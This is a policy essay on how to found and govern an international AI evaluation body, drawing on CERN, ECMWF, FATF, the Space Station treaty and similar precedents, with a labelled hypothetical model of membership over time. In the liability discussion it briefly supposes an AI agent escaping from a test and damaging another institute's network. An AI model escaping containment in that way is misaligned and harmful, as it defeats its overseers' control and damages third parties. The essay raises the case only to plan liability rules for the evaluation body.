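CERN and ECMWF differ on who controls the budget. CERN can adopt one with the votes of two thirds of the members voting, while ECMWF also requires those two thirds to pay at least two thirds of the contributions. The annex to ECMWF's convention lists provisional shares for 19 countries, including 21.12 percent for West Germany, 19.75 for France and 16.66 for Britain. With those shares, any two of the three could block a budget, whereas under CERN's rule it would take seven of the 19 countries.

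The countries that pay most will probably ask an evaluation body to adopt ECMWF's rule, which is reasonable for spending decisions. The rule should not extend to decisions on what to test or publish, because those countries may also be home to the developers.

New members pay extra in both organisations. CERN charges them for part of the capital already spent on the programmes they join, and ECMWF for part of its past expenditure, normally reducing the older members' contributions by the same amount. An evaluation body should charge less for its past investment, since its chips and test questions lose value within a few years.

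### Core, associate and observer seats

Just before the Network's launch, Adan and colleagues suggested that it could offer three kinds of membership. Core members, with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and see all shared material. Associates, whose governments are only beginning to work on AI safety, would join working groups and see some of the shared material. Observers could be other governments, international organisations, universities or AI companies, and would contribute to particular projects.

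One proposal would create a small secretariat. The most developed institutes, probably the British and American ones, would hold permanent positions, and one to three other positions would rotate among the remaining core members. Associates and observers would advise the secretariat. Companies would not belong to the group that sets priorities. They also would not give the whole Network access to unreleased models, because some members might not keep the models secure.

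According to AISI's list, the Network still had only its ten founding members in July 2026. The proposal also shows the risk of reserving seats for particular institutes, since the American one changed its name and priorities within eight months. Reserving them by a criterion works better. The IAEA's Statute reserves places on its board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and ECMWF's finance committee always includes the four largest contributors, plus a fifth of the others in rotation. An evaluation body could reserve seats for the institutes that ran the most joint tests in the previous two years. For this to be fair, the body would have to give poorer institutes the computing power to run tests.

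Associate status can also serve as a trial period, as it did for Slovenia at CERN. The treaty should set a date for deciding on full membership, because governments may otherwise postpone the decision indefinitely.

### Whether to admit China

China has some of the world's leading developers but is not in the Network. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) describes models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as nearly as powerful as the best American ones and likely to pose many of the same risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A body that never examined these models would miss a large part of the danger, and the developers' own published evaluations may not make up for it. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites a finding by the research group Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety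 evaluation results with any release in the past year.

The case against is about trust. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He was talking about promises to slow development, which are harder to check than test results, but a shared laboratory also depends on trust. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to extract the outputs of American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless, as The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports. Evaluators' most useful secrets include methods for drawing out a model's full abilities, and a rival could also use these to build better models. The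 same month, Washington held models back from Britain, a close ally, so it is unlikely to send them to a laboratory with Chinese staff.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups for setting AI safety standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* rates them as follows:

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise |
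|---|---|---|---|
| The ten countries and the EU that endorsed the Seoul statement | High | Low | High |
| The US and China, possibly with the others | Medium | Medium | High |
| Worldwide membership | Low | High | Low |

These ratings are judgements, and they concern standards, which anyone may read. For a laboratory that holds secrets, the small group's advantage is larger.

The body could also learn a good deal about Chinese models without China as a member. Anyone can download many of these models, so evaluators can test them after release without permission. If China joined, evaluators would gain access to models before release and knowledge of the developers' own safeguards.

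Adan and colleagues suggest making China an associate, or inviting particular institutions, such as the Shanghai AI Lab or a research centre at Tsinghua University, as observers. Britain similarly invited Chinese officials to only some sessions of its 2023 summit. But Beijing may well refuse a lesser seat. Lim (2026) writes in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that it wants an equal seat where AI standards are set. An account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could be used to contain the country. China also has its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

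A group could avoid the insult by leaving out both powers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for building AI models, with roles ranging from founding member to research partner. This approach suits evaluation less well, because the group would mostly be testing other countries' models.

The founders would do best to start with governments that already trust each other with secrets, and to write entry conditions that China could in principle meet, such as accepting security inspections and giving access to its developers' models. Meanwhile, they can invite Chinese experts to work on methods that are safe to publish. Warnings about incidents can go through the dialogue that the US and China set up in September, where the US has proposed a notification system.

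### When a large payer leaves

If a member that pays a share *s* of the budget leaves and spending stays the same, the other members' contributions rise by *s*/(1 − *s*). Under ECMWF's convention, an increase of one fifth dissolves the centre unless the remaining members vote to continue. A departure causes an increase that large when the member's share is at least one sixth. On the provisional scale, West Germany's departure would have raised the others' contributions by 26.8 percent, France's by 24.6 percent, and Britain's by 19.99 percent, just below the threshold.

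Automatic dissolution seems too drastic for an evaluation body, since a large member could threaten to close it by leaving. A cap on contributions would be safer. If no member pays more than a sixth of the budget, no single departure can raise the others' bills by more than a fifth. CERN's council can set such a cap for each programme.

| What is at stake | CERN | ECMWF |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | No general rule; the council can set a minimum period of participation in a programme | The leaver keeps paying towards commitments made before its departure took effect |
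| Property | No rule while CERN continues | The leaver loses its share and compensates the centre for property lost on its territory |
| Staff | No rule on the leaver's nationals | No rule on the leaver's nationals, but no post may be reserved for one nationality |
| Data and results | Public | The centre owns them; members receive free licences for weather forecasting |
| Confidential results | No rule | No specific rule, though the leaver's earlier obligations continue |
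| Closure | Fewer than five members | Others' contributions rise by a fifth, unless they vote to continue |

Suppose a member that covers 20 percent of the budget leaves while the body still owes €60 million on a computing contract. Under ECMWF's rule on debts, the departing member owes €12 million of that. Without such a rule, it would still owe contributions already due, but it could argue that the remaining members should pay the later instalments.

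Staff need their own clause. Evaluators whom the body employs directly should be able to finish their contracts even if their country leaves. Those on loan from the country's institute will probably go home, and the body should cancel their access to models on the day the departure takes effect, or earlier if it has reason to worry.

Neither convention offers a good model for protecting secrets when a member leaves. An evaluation treaty should oblige a former member to return or destroy its copies and to keep whatever its officials remember confidential indefinitely. It should also state that the body keeps the test questions and results that the member contributed, because otherwise one departure could spoil years of comparisons. Such promises are hard to enforce against a government that has left, so it is safer for members to read sensitive findings on the body's own computers, leaving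 few copies to recover.

### Suspension and expulsion

Under CERN's convention, two thirds of all the members can vote to expel a member that fails to fulfil its obligations. ECMWF requires a unanimous vote of the other members, so any one of them can block an expulsion. In a body of ten, expulsion would take seven votes under CERN's rule and nine under ECMWF's. An expelled ECMWF member has the same debts as one that leaves by choice.

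Expulsion is a poor response to a leak, because it takes time and ends the body's influence over the offender. Suspension lets the member return. The *Convention of the World Meteorological Organization* (2011) has a separate article on suspension for unpaid dues and other breaches. An evaluation treaty could let the director cut off a member's access to secret files immediately, subject to a vote of the other members within, say, 30 days. Until they decide, the member should keep its vote on other matters, so that the director can't use this power to swing a close decision.

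A memorandum usually needs neither procedure. If one agency leaks information, the others can immediately stop sending it reports, because they have no legal duty to share them. They can also sign a new memorandum without it. Such procedures become useful once a non-binding body has a plenary, a budget or a reputation that members want to keep. The Financial Action Task Force, which has no founding treaty, suspended Russia in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia still had to pay contributions but could no longer attend meetings.

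## How to combine binding and non-binding instruments

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no founding treaty, but it was able to suspend Russia because it has members, a plenary and a secretariat. Governments have combined binding and non-binding texts in other ways, and the founders of an evaluation body could copy any of five patterns.

| Pattern | Binding part | More flexible part | Dates |
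|---|---|---|---|
| Political charter with a secretariat | The host organisation's treaty; members' own laws | The charter or mandate | FATF 1989; Financial Stability Board 2009 |
| Treaty for the frame, memoranda for the work | Space Station agreement | Memoranda between space agencies | Signed 1998, in force 2001 |
| Arrangement between national laboratories | Metre Convention | Mutual recognition arrangement | 1875 and 1999 |
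| New body inside an existing organisation | OECD decision and a separate treaty | The body's work programme | 1974, treaty in force 1976 |
| Memorandum first, treaty later | Square Kilometre Array convention | Memoranda, then a company | 2000, 2011 and 2021 |

### The Financial Action Task Force

G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in July 1989 with one short paragraph in their Paris summit declaration. They wanted it to review how countries kept drug money out of banks. Its 16 members agreed on 40 recommendations within a year, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). These set out the laws, supervision and police work a country needs to detect and punish money laundering.

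The FATF worked under temporary mandates for three decades. Ministers made the mandate open-ended in April 2019 but did not turn it into a treaty. Paragraph 48 of FATF's *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019) rules out "any legal rights or obligations". The members decide by consensus in the plenary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty organisation of mostly wealthy countries, provides the secretariat at its Paris headquarters, so the FATF has permanent staff even though it has no founding treaty under which to employ them.

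Members put pressure on each other through peer review. Experts from several countries examine another member's laws and practice, and the FATF publishes their report. France, Sweden and Britain volunteered to go first, in September 1991. By 1993 nearly all members had made it a crime to launder drug money. Members adopted reviews of Canada and Türkiye as recently as June 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force’s June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026).

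The FATF's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows how fast such a body can act. Seven weeks later, on 29 and 30 October, its members met in Washington and adopted eight recommendations against terrorist financing. International Information Programs' *FATF Cracks Down on Terrorist Financing* (2001) reproduces the text and its deadlines, which required members to assess themselves by the end of December and comply by June 2002. OECD's *FATF Acts Against Terrorist Financing, Money Laundering and Non-cooperative Jurisdictions* (2002) records that they had finished the first phase of the self-assessment by 1 February 2002.

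The FATF also relied on binding law that other bodies had made. Its first recommendation of October 2001 told countries to ratify the UN's 1999 convention on terrorist financing, which was not yet in force. In 2019 the UN Security Council made one of the FATF's principles binding on all UN members by requiring them to criminalise terrorist financing even without a link to a specific attack. An evaluation body could likewise develop a rule as a recommendation, then ask governments to make it law once it has proved useful.

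One weakness is that countries can adopt the laws the FATF recommends without enforcing them. Reviews in the early 2000s found that many had done this. Since 2013, the FATF has assessed results as well as laws. By 2019, two thirds of completed assessments across its worldwide network still found that countries were not prosecuting terrorist financing effectively.

The FATF's legal status is also uncertain. De Vido (2015), in *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)*, calls it a "soft organisation" and notes that no international court has decided who is responsible for such a body's wrongful acts. An evaluation body could face that question sooner than the FATF, for instance if it leaked a developer's secrets.

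### How the Financial Stability Board acquired legal personality

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) began as a forum that G7 finance ministers and central bank governors set up in February 1999. G20 leaders re-established it under its present name in April 2009, during the financial crisis, and it adopted a charter that September. In November 2011, G20 leaders asked for it to be put on a more permanent footing.

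Seven months later, the FSB (2012) reported that it considered a treaty-based organisation inappropriate "at this juncture" and had chosen to become an association under Swiss law. For immunities, it relied on the headquarters agreement between Switzerland and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel-based bank for central banks. The BIS would continue to fund the board in full, so members owed no fee. The board planned to review the question of immunities after five years.

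The association came into being on 28 January 2013 (FSB, 2013). Becoming a legal person changed little for the members. Under the *Articles of Association of the Financial Stability Board* (FSB, 2013), they are not liable for its debts, can leave at any time and are not bound by its policy decisions. The charter still governs the policy work, while the Swiss articles cover matters such as the budget, the audit and who may sign for the association.

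The Financial Stability Board's main weakness is its dependence on a single host, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), for money and legal protection. The BIS earns its own income from banking, and no AI organisation has a comparable source. An evaluation body would need a government or a foundation to pay for its computers before it could copy this arrangement.

An evaluation body modelled on the FATF and FSB could open within months. Ministers would adopt a charter, and an existing organisation would employ the secretariat and extend its immunities to the staff, if the organisation's treaty allowed that. A plenary of national institutes would choose the tests. One weakness of both models is that, under consensus, a single member could stop an unwelcome finding from being published, so the charter should let the director publish a report without the plenary's consent.

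### Trager's standards body

Trager wants to use this pattern to regulate AI without a treaty. Participating countries would found a standards body through a summit or ministerial declaration, which he thinks could take only months. They would then agree on safety standards and write them into national law. The standards could ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks, require companies to accept outside evaluations, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision.

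The body would certify the countries that met the standards and publicly identify the others. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines from the rest, South Korea could withhold its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold materials needed to make chips. The scheme follows the FATF's practice of listing countries with weak controls. Banks often stop doing business in the countries on its blacklist, because mishandling one customer can cost them billions in fines. The FATF now has 40 members, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to applying its standards.

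Shlomit Wagman, who worked on designing and evaluating the FATF's standards, made a similar case in Fortune in May 2026. She argues that the financial system changed behaviour without decades of treaty ratification because it placed duties on both governments and companies.

The obvious objection is that such bodies do not test products. Trager acknowledges that the FATF and the international aviation and shipping organisations assess whether governments regulate companies properly, and do not inspect the companies themselves. A country could therefore pass its review while one of its developers released a model that no outsider had examined well. Even if the standards required outside evaluations, someone would still have to carry them out, and a reviewer could not tell from reading the law whether the evaluators had tried hard enough.

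Trager considers compliance easy to verify because laws are public. Anyone can look up whether the US requires companies to report AI incidents, but the text of a law doesn't show whether it is enforced. The FATF had to start assessing results because countries with good laws were not enforcing them. A standards body for AI would probably need similar reviews within a few years, with visits to national regulators and access to at least some test reports.

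Trager expects China and the US to join, especially if their trading partners do. Chatham House is more pessimistic about enforceable agreements. It argues that the US can regulate its own industry if it wants to and has no incentive to bind it internationally, while China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training. Trager's plan avoids China's objection because it does not require inspectors. The export threat is also credible, since American chip designers rely on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But countries that used it against the US could lose access to most frontier models in return, so they would probably hesitate.

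The proposed standards body works best alongside a shared evaluation body. The standards body would require countries to have frontier models tested and would define a competent test. The evaluation body would do the testing, or check the national institutes that do it. The two bodies should stay separate, because evaluators who depend on developers' cooperation will get less of it if they also decide which countries may buy chips.

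### A treaty for the frame and memoranda for the work

On 29 January 1998, the US, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European states signed a treaty in Washington on the International Space Station. NASA, the American space agency, signed separate memoranda with the Canadian, European and Russian agencies that day and one with Japan's government in February. A third layer of agreements between the agencies covers individual pieces of work.

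The treaty covers matters the agencies could not have settled alone, such as which country's criminal law applies on board, who owns an invention and who pays for damage. According to the treaty's preamble, as printed in a bill before the Canadian Parliament, the memoranda "provide detailed provisions in implementation of this Agreement". They specify who builds which part and how the partners share the station. For example, the European agency keeps 51 percent of the space for experiments in its Columbus laboratory, and NASA and Canada divide the rest. The memoranda are subject to the treaty, and the third layer is subject to the memoranda, so the partners know which text prevails if two conflict.

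These memoranda contain firmer commitments than the ones between AI institutes. The treaty refers to the "rights or obligations" in them, which suggests that the partners meant them to be binding. The agencies can rewrite them without approval from fifteen parliaments, which is an advantage over a single long treaty.

The International Space Station treaty entered into force on 27 March 2001, once Japan, Russia and the US had ratified it. By then the station's first module had been in orbit for 28 months, and astronauts had lived on board for almost five months. The governments had signed a separate arrangement in 1998 to apply the treaty, as far as their laws allowed, until it took effect.

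Funding is a weak point of the International Space Station treaty, because it makes each partner's spending subject to its own budget procedures. In 2001 the US cancelled a living module and a rescue vehicle after large cost overruns. The partners had expected a crew of up to seven, but the permanent crew was limited to three until it grew to six in 2009. Europe and Japan protested that the laboratories they were building would have too few people to work in them, but the US had not promised to spend money that Congress had not approved.

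The arrangement also depends heavily on NASA, which is a party to all four memoranda. In an evaluation body, the same design would make everyone's access to models depend on one institute. The events of September 2026 show how risky that can be if the institute is American. A single memorandum among all the institutes would be safer.

The partners in the International Space Station have stayed together partly because they depend on each other. Russian spacecraft help keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels provide most of its power. In July 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it would leave the station after 2024, but the following year it agreed to stay until 2028.

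For AI testing, a short treaty could give the body legal personality and immunities, oblige members to protect its files, settle who owns the tests and name the institutes that carry out the work. A memorandum would then divide the tasks. If Britain provided a secure computing centre, for example, the memorandum could reserve 51 percent of its hours for the British institute and split the remainder among the other institutes, so that one without its own computers could repeat a test when a new model came out. A plan for each exercise would list the models, the tools and the people with access.

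The treaty should also borrow the Space Station's *cross-waiver of liability*, under which the partners promise not to sue each other for damage caused during joint work, except in cases such as wilful misconduct. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Britain and damaged the Japanese institute's network, Japan would bear its own loss. Institutes would then be more willing to host dangerous tests. The waiver would not cover claims by outside companies.

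### An arrangement between laboratories under an old treaty

Seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in 1875. It created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, a laboratory at Sèvres, outside Paris, to keep the standard metre and kilogram. A committee of scientists supervises the bureau, and a conference of member states meets every few years. The members have revised the convention only once, in 1921, mainly so that the bureau could work on other units.

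But the convention did not oblige countries to accept each other's measurements, so manufacturers sometimes had to have an instrument recalibrated for a foreign regulator. On 14 October 1999, the directors of 38 national measurement institutes and representatives of two international organisations signed a mutual recognition arrangement. It is a technical arrangement between laboratories rather than a treaty, though the directors signed with the approval of their authorities. Institutes from about 100 countries now take part.

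An institute earns recognition in three steps:

1. It takes part in comparisons in which several institutes measure the same object or quantity.
2. It runs a quality system that other institutes review.
3. It submits a list of the measurements it can make, with their uncertainty. After experts from other institutes have checked the list, the bureau publishes it in a database.

In a comparison, the organisers calculate a reference value *x*ᵣ, usually from all the institutes' results, and subtract it from each institute's result *x*. The difference, *d* = *x* − *x*ᵣ, has an uncertainty *U*, chosen to cover about 95 percent of the expected variation. If *d* is larger in magnitude than *U*, the institute has probably made an error or understated its uncertainty.

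AI institutes could use the same method. In a hypothetical example, eight institutes each run 200 hacking tasks on the same downloadable model, and the reference value is a 40 percent success rate. If each task were an independent trial and the reference value were exact, *U* would be 2 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 7 percentage points.

| Institute | Success rate | *d* | Within *U*? |
|---|---|---|---|
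| A | 43 percent | 3 points | Yes |
| B | 52 percent | 12 points | No |
| C | 29 percent | −11 points | No |

Institute B may have given the model better tools, and institute C may have stopped each attempt too early. Both would have to explain the difference before the other institutes relied on their results for this kind of test. B's result might be the most useful, since evaluators want to know the most a model can do. The organisers would therefore have to either define the allowed tools and time before the comparison or take the highest confirmed result as the reference.

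The measurement arrangement's main weakness is that it commits only the laboratories. A regulator can refuse a certificate that its own country's institute recognises, unless national law or a trade agreement requires acceptance. Comparisons can also take years, because a fragile object may have to travel from one institute to the next. Institutes could send each other a copy of an AI model in hours, but developers replace models so often that a two-year comparison would cover a model that few people still used.

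For AI institutes, recognition would mean that a British report on a model's hacking ability counted in Canada without a second test. Developers would also gain, since they would have to prepare fewer models for testing. But comparisons between institutes work only if all of them can obtain the same model, so they would have to use downloadable models. An institute's skill at testing these models would then be the evidence for trusting its confidential reports on unreleased ones.

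Some national AI institutes already have ties to the Metre Convention, though AI has no equivalent treaty of its own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which represents the US in the measurement arrangement. France's AI security institute includes the country's national metrology laboratory. The founders could ask the convention's committee to sponsor comparisons of AI tests. The convention's laboratories know how to calculate uncertainty and run a fair comparison, but they are not set up to guard information about how a model could help someone make a biological weapon. This route would therefore suit the part of the work that is published.

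### A new body inside an existing organisation

The International Energy Agency (IEA) grew out of the oil embargo that Arab producers imposed in October 1973. The US called a conference of large oil consumers in Washington in February 1974. On 15 November, the OECD's council decided to create the agency as an autonomous body within the OECD. Three days later, sixteen countries signed a treaty on oil emergencies. They applied it provisionally at once, and it entered into force in January 1976.

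Both texts were binding. The council's decision placed the agency within the OECD. Its staff work for the OECD and have the OECD's immunities, so the founders did not have to negotiate a headquarters agreement with France. The treaty set out the members' duties, above all to keep oil in reserve and share it in an emergency. The agency has its own governing board and executive director, and its members pay for its budget.

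The founders of the International Energy Agency could also start without unanimous support. Under the OECD's convention, a decision needs the agreement of all members, but a member that abstains does not block the decision and is not bound by it. France, Finland and Greece abstained from the 1974 decision that created the agency. France hosted the agency in Paris for almost two decades before joining in 1992.

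The treaty contains an unusual procedure for turning a finding into action. If the secretariat finds that the group has lost at least 7 percent of its oil supply, members must cut consumption and share oil unless the governing board votes by a special majority to stop them. In practice, members have preferred to agree on joint releases from their reserves, as they did in 1991, 2005 and 2022. An evaluation treaty could use the same procedure for a less drastic step. If the director found that a model gave serious help with a biological attack, every member would have to warn its regulators within 48 hours unless the board voted otherwise. A government that wanted to block the warning would have to win a vote, whereas under consensus it could do so by withholding its agreement.

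The weak point of the IEA's arrangement is that its treaty admits only OECD members. China and India are among the world's largest oil importers, but they could become only associates, not full members. India formally asked for full membership in 2023, but changing the rule would mean amending the treaty.

An AI evaluation body inside the OECD would have a similar problem from the start. Singapore and Kenya belong to the Network but not to the OECD, and Singapore's institute is one of only two that ran models in all three joint tests. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency is a better precedent because its statute has let non-OECD countries such as Argentina join. The council's decision on an AI body should include a similar clause and give non-members a full vote.

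The OECD would be a convenient host. Governments adopted its AI principles in 2019, and in 2024 the OECD joined forces with the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on responsible AI. Most of the Network's governments already pay contributions to the OECD. But the US is also a member and could block the body by voting against it. The founders would have to persuade the US at least to abstain, as France did in 1974, or choose another host.

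They would also need to decide whether to add a treaty. The OECD decision alone could provide staff, offices and immunities quickly, and would probably be enough for an advisory laboratory. They would need a treaty only for duties that the council's decision could not easily impose on members. Sixteen governments concluded both texts in nine months because an oil shortage had just damaged all their economies, and AI has not yet caused a similar common emergency.

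### Starting with a memorandum and converting to a treaty

The Square Kilometre Array, a pair of radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, has had three legal forms. In August 2000, representatives of eleven countries signed a memorandum that set up a steering committee. In December 2011 the project became a British non-profit company, which could employ engineers and pay for the design. In March 2019, seven countries signed a convention in Rome to turn it into an intergovernmental organisation, the SKA Observatory. The convention entered into force on 15 January 2021, and construction began that July.

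The move from design to construction prompted the conversion. Research agencies could support a design office through a company, but building the telescopes and running them for their first decade would cost about €2 billion, and the partners expected them to operate for some 50 years. Only governments could make commitments on that scale, and each wanted assurance that the others would not leave after the next election. An international organisation could also be exempt from taxes and customs duties on equipment, and could set its own purchasing rules so that each member's industry received a fair share of the contracts.

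The company's members had settled the most divisive questions before the treaty talks began in October 2015. They chose the two telescope sites in 2012 and the headquarters, near Manchester, in 2015. Engineers could continue the design while diplomats negotiated the treaty.

Even so, the treaty took five years and three months from the first talks to entry into force. It required five ratifications, including those of all three host countries, so any one of Australia, Britain and South Africa could have blocked it. The project also lost some participants in the conversion, at least for a time. New Zealand had helped to found the company but decided in 2019 not to become a member of the observatory, and Canada, another member of the company, joined only in 2024. The company's staff, contracts and property also had to move to the new organisation.

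An AI evaluation body could follow the same path. The institutes would first sign a memorandum and test downloadable models together. Once they needed a joint computing contract, they would form an association under one country's law. A treaty would follow when the body began to hold unreleased models on its own computers, because its files would then need protection in every member state. If treaty talks began in January 2027 and moved at the Square Kilometre Array's pace, the treaty would enter into force around April 2032. The members should therefore start talks while the memorandum is still new, rather than wait until a developer refuses to hand over a model.

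A memorandum meant to be temporary may become permanent. The FATF has had no treaty for 37 years, and its members are content because it needs neither a laboratory nor much money. An evaluation body may need both, but institutes that have grown used to controlling the work may not want their foreign ministries to take over. The memorandum should therefore require the participants to decide whether to adopt a treaty once a specified event occurs, such as the first contract worth more than €20 million, and by a fixed date in any case.

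A developer that agrees to give its model to a British or Swiss association has not agreed to give it to an international organisation with different members. Unless the contract allows a transfer, the new body will have to negotiate access again with every company, and some may use the opportunity to ask for weaker tests. The first access agreement should state that it passes to a successor body with the same security rules, and let the developer object only if a new member joins. Staff contracts and agreements on who owns the test questions need a similar clause.

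Participants that have not ratified when the treaty takes effect should keep an associate seat for a fixed period, perhaps two years. They could still help design tests, but would lose their vote on the budget and their access to the most sensitive findings. A participant that has not ratified may still be interested in the work, as New Zealand and Canada were in astronomy when they left the telescope project. An institute whose parliament is slow to ratify may also have the best annotators for its language.

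## A worked comparison for ten countries

A calculation can show how much the legal form might matter over fifteen years. It compares three ways to found a body with ten member countries: a memorandum alone, a treaty alone, and a memorandum that a treaty later replaces, as in the Square Kilometre Array project. The numbers are invented, so the results are not forecasts. The results help a drafter see which facts would change the answer.

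### The invented numbers

Months are counted from the day the governments decide to found the body. Joint work starts in month 6 under the memorandum and in month 30 under the treaty, once it enters into force. In the staged design, the members start work under a memorandum in month 6 and switch to the treaty in month 30.

Each year, every member has a 10 percent chance of getting a government hostile to the body. Of these governments, 80 percent leave under the memorandum and 30 percent leave under the treaty, where leaving takes more effort. The yearly chance that a member leaves is therefore 8 percent under the memorandum (0.10 × 0.80) and 3 percent under the treaty (0.10 × 0.30). No country joins later or returns after leaving.

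### Counting member-years

A *member-year* is one country taking part in the body's work for one year. The expected number of member-years by year T is

N(1 − e^(−k(T − s))) / k

- N is the number of members at the start, here 10.
- s is the year in which work starts, 0.5 for the memorandum and 2.5 for the treaty.
- T is the year in which the count ends, so T − s is how long the body has been working.
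- k is the exit rate, −ln(1 − yearly exit), where ln is the natural logarithm. It spreads the yearly chance of leaving evenly over the year, and equals 0.0834 for the memorandum and 0.0305 for the treaty.
- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

After *t* years of work, the chance that a given member remains is e^(−k*t*). Multiplying this by N gives the expected membership, and adding up the expected membership from s to T gives the formula. For the memorandum after five years, the formula gives 10 × (1 − e^(−0.0834 × 4.5)) / 0.0834, or 37.5.

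The staged design starts with two years under the memorandum, which produce 18.4 member-years and leave 8.5 members on average. These members then continue under the treaty, which has a lower exit rate.

| Design | Member-years after 5 years | Member-years after 15 years | Members left in year 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | 37.5 | 84 | 3.0 |
| Treaty | 24.1 | 104 | 6.8 |
| Memorandum, then treaty | 38.8 | 106 | 5.8 |

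The treaty overtakes the memorandum after about nine and a half years. The staged design is ahead of both at years 5 and 15, but the treaty alone would pass it after a little over 17 years because the treaty starts with all ten members.

That last advantage comes partly from assuming that no government turns against the body while the treaty is under negotiation. If hostile governments can also appear before work starts, and 80 percent of them then refuse to join, the treaty begins with 8.1 members and the memorandum with 9.6. The 15-year totals become 81 for the memorandum, 84 for the treaty and 102 for the staged design. Most of the treaty's lead disappears, but the staged design keeps its lead because its members are already working together during the negotiations.

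### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time and shows when the treaty would overtake the memorandum.

| Change | Treaty overtakes after |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6 years |
| Yearly exit under the treaty is 1 percent | 8.5 years |
| Yearly exit under the treaty is 6 percent | 13.2 years |
| Yearly exit under the treaty is 7 percent | 16.9 years |
| Yearly exit under the memorandum is 4 percent | 19.1 years |
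| Hostile governments are half as common, so exit is 4 and 1.5 percent | 13.3 years |
| Treaty starts in month 48 | 12.7 years |
| Treaty starts in month 60 | 14.5 years |

The result depends most on how much the treaty reduces withdrawals. If hostile governments leave a treaty as readily as a memorandum, the treaty never catches up, because it starts two years later. Delaying the start by eighteen months moves the crossing point by only about three years.

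Real treaties lose members much more slowly than the invented one, which loses almost a third of its members in twelve and a half years. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted 74,255 ratifications of multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, but only 572 cases in which a state left while the others stayed, or less than one exit per hundred ratifications. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found 387 withdrawals from treaty-based organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across 534 bodies. They also report an estimate that governments carry out only about a tenth of their threats to leave. The assumption that 30 percent of hostile governments would leave a treaty is therefore probably too pessimistic.

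Correcting this alone changes little, as the second row of the table shows. The exit rate under a memorandum matters more, and nobody has measured it. Schmidt excludes informal agreements because outsiders cannot observe when a state enters or leaves them. If governments seldom leave memoranda either, a treaty prevents few exits and takes much longer to make up for its late start.

American agreements illustrate this. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko's study discussed earlier, used 7,966 of them in its working-paper version. For a typical agreement, the estimated chance of ending within the observation period was 15 percent if the Senate had approved it as a treaty and 50 percent if it was an executive agreement. Spread over 30 years, that is about 0.5 and 2.3 percent a year. With those rates in the formula, the treaty needs about 16 years to overtake the other form, even though its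 yearly exit rate is less than a quarter of the executive agreement's. The rates are only a stand-in for a comparison with memoranda, since both kinds of agreement bind the US. They also include the planned endings that Koremenos objects to counting.

Schmidt found that after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years, while countries outside the treaty did not react this way. A hostile government that wants other deals with the same partners might therefore stay. But Finke expects governments to change their minds about the risks and benefits of AI faster than they do in other fields. Hostile governments would then be more common than the historical record suggests, and so would the exits that a treaty could prevent.

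Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that about half of the states that withdrew from an international organisation later returned to it. If half of the invented countries that leave return after four years, the 15-year totals rise to about 98 member-years for the memorandum and 109 for the treaty, and the treaty's lead shrinks from 20 member-years to 11. The lead would shrink to about 6 if returning to the treaty required a new vote in parliament that no government could win.

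A start in month 30 is optimistic. *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a list of 50 treaties by the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, gives a median of 1.86 years between adoption and entry into force for treaties that are not mainly about intellectual property. An evaluation treaty that took as long would have to be negotiated in under eight months to start in month 30. Month 48 is a safer assumption because it leaves more than two years for negotiation. Even that could be too early, since the Council of Europe's AI convention still had only one ratification in October 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

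### Adding the cost of outdated rules

So far, the comparison has counted a year spent testing for the wrong dangers the same as any other year. Suppose the body's mandate needs revising every 12 months, and members begin each revision only when the need appears. The mandate is then outdated for as long as the procedure takes. If agencies take two months to amend a memorandum, the mandate is outdated a sixth of the time. If changing a treaty's technical annex takes four months, it is outdated a third of the time. If an amendment takes 30 months to ratify, the mandate stays outdated, because two more revisions come due before the amendment enters into force.

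Counting only member-years with a current mandate changes the ranking. The table shows the totals after 15 years for three speeds of change, again assuming that the procedure takes two months for the memorandum and four for the treaty's annex.

| Mandate needs revising every | Memorandum | Treaty with annex | Memorandum, then treaty with annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 77 | 87 | 90 |
| 12 months | 70 | 69 | 74 |
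| 6 months | 56 | 35 | 42 |

If the mandate needs revising every year, the treaty loses its lead over the memorandum. It regains the lead if revisions are needed only every two years, and falls far behind if they are needed every six months. A treaty that relied on ratified amendments would do far worse. Even if its mandate were current when it entered into force, it would produce only about 10 current member-years in total, all in the first year.

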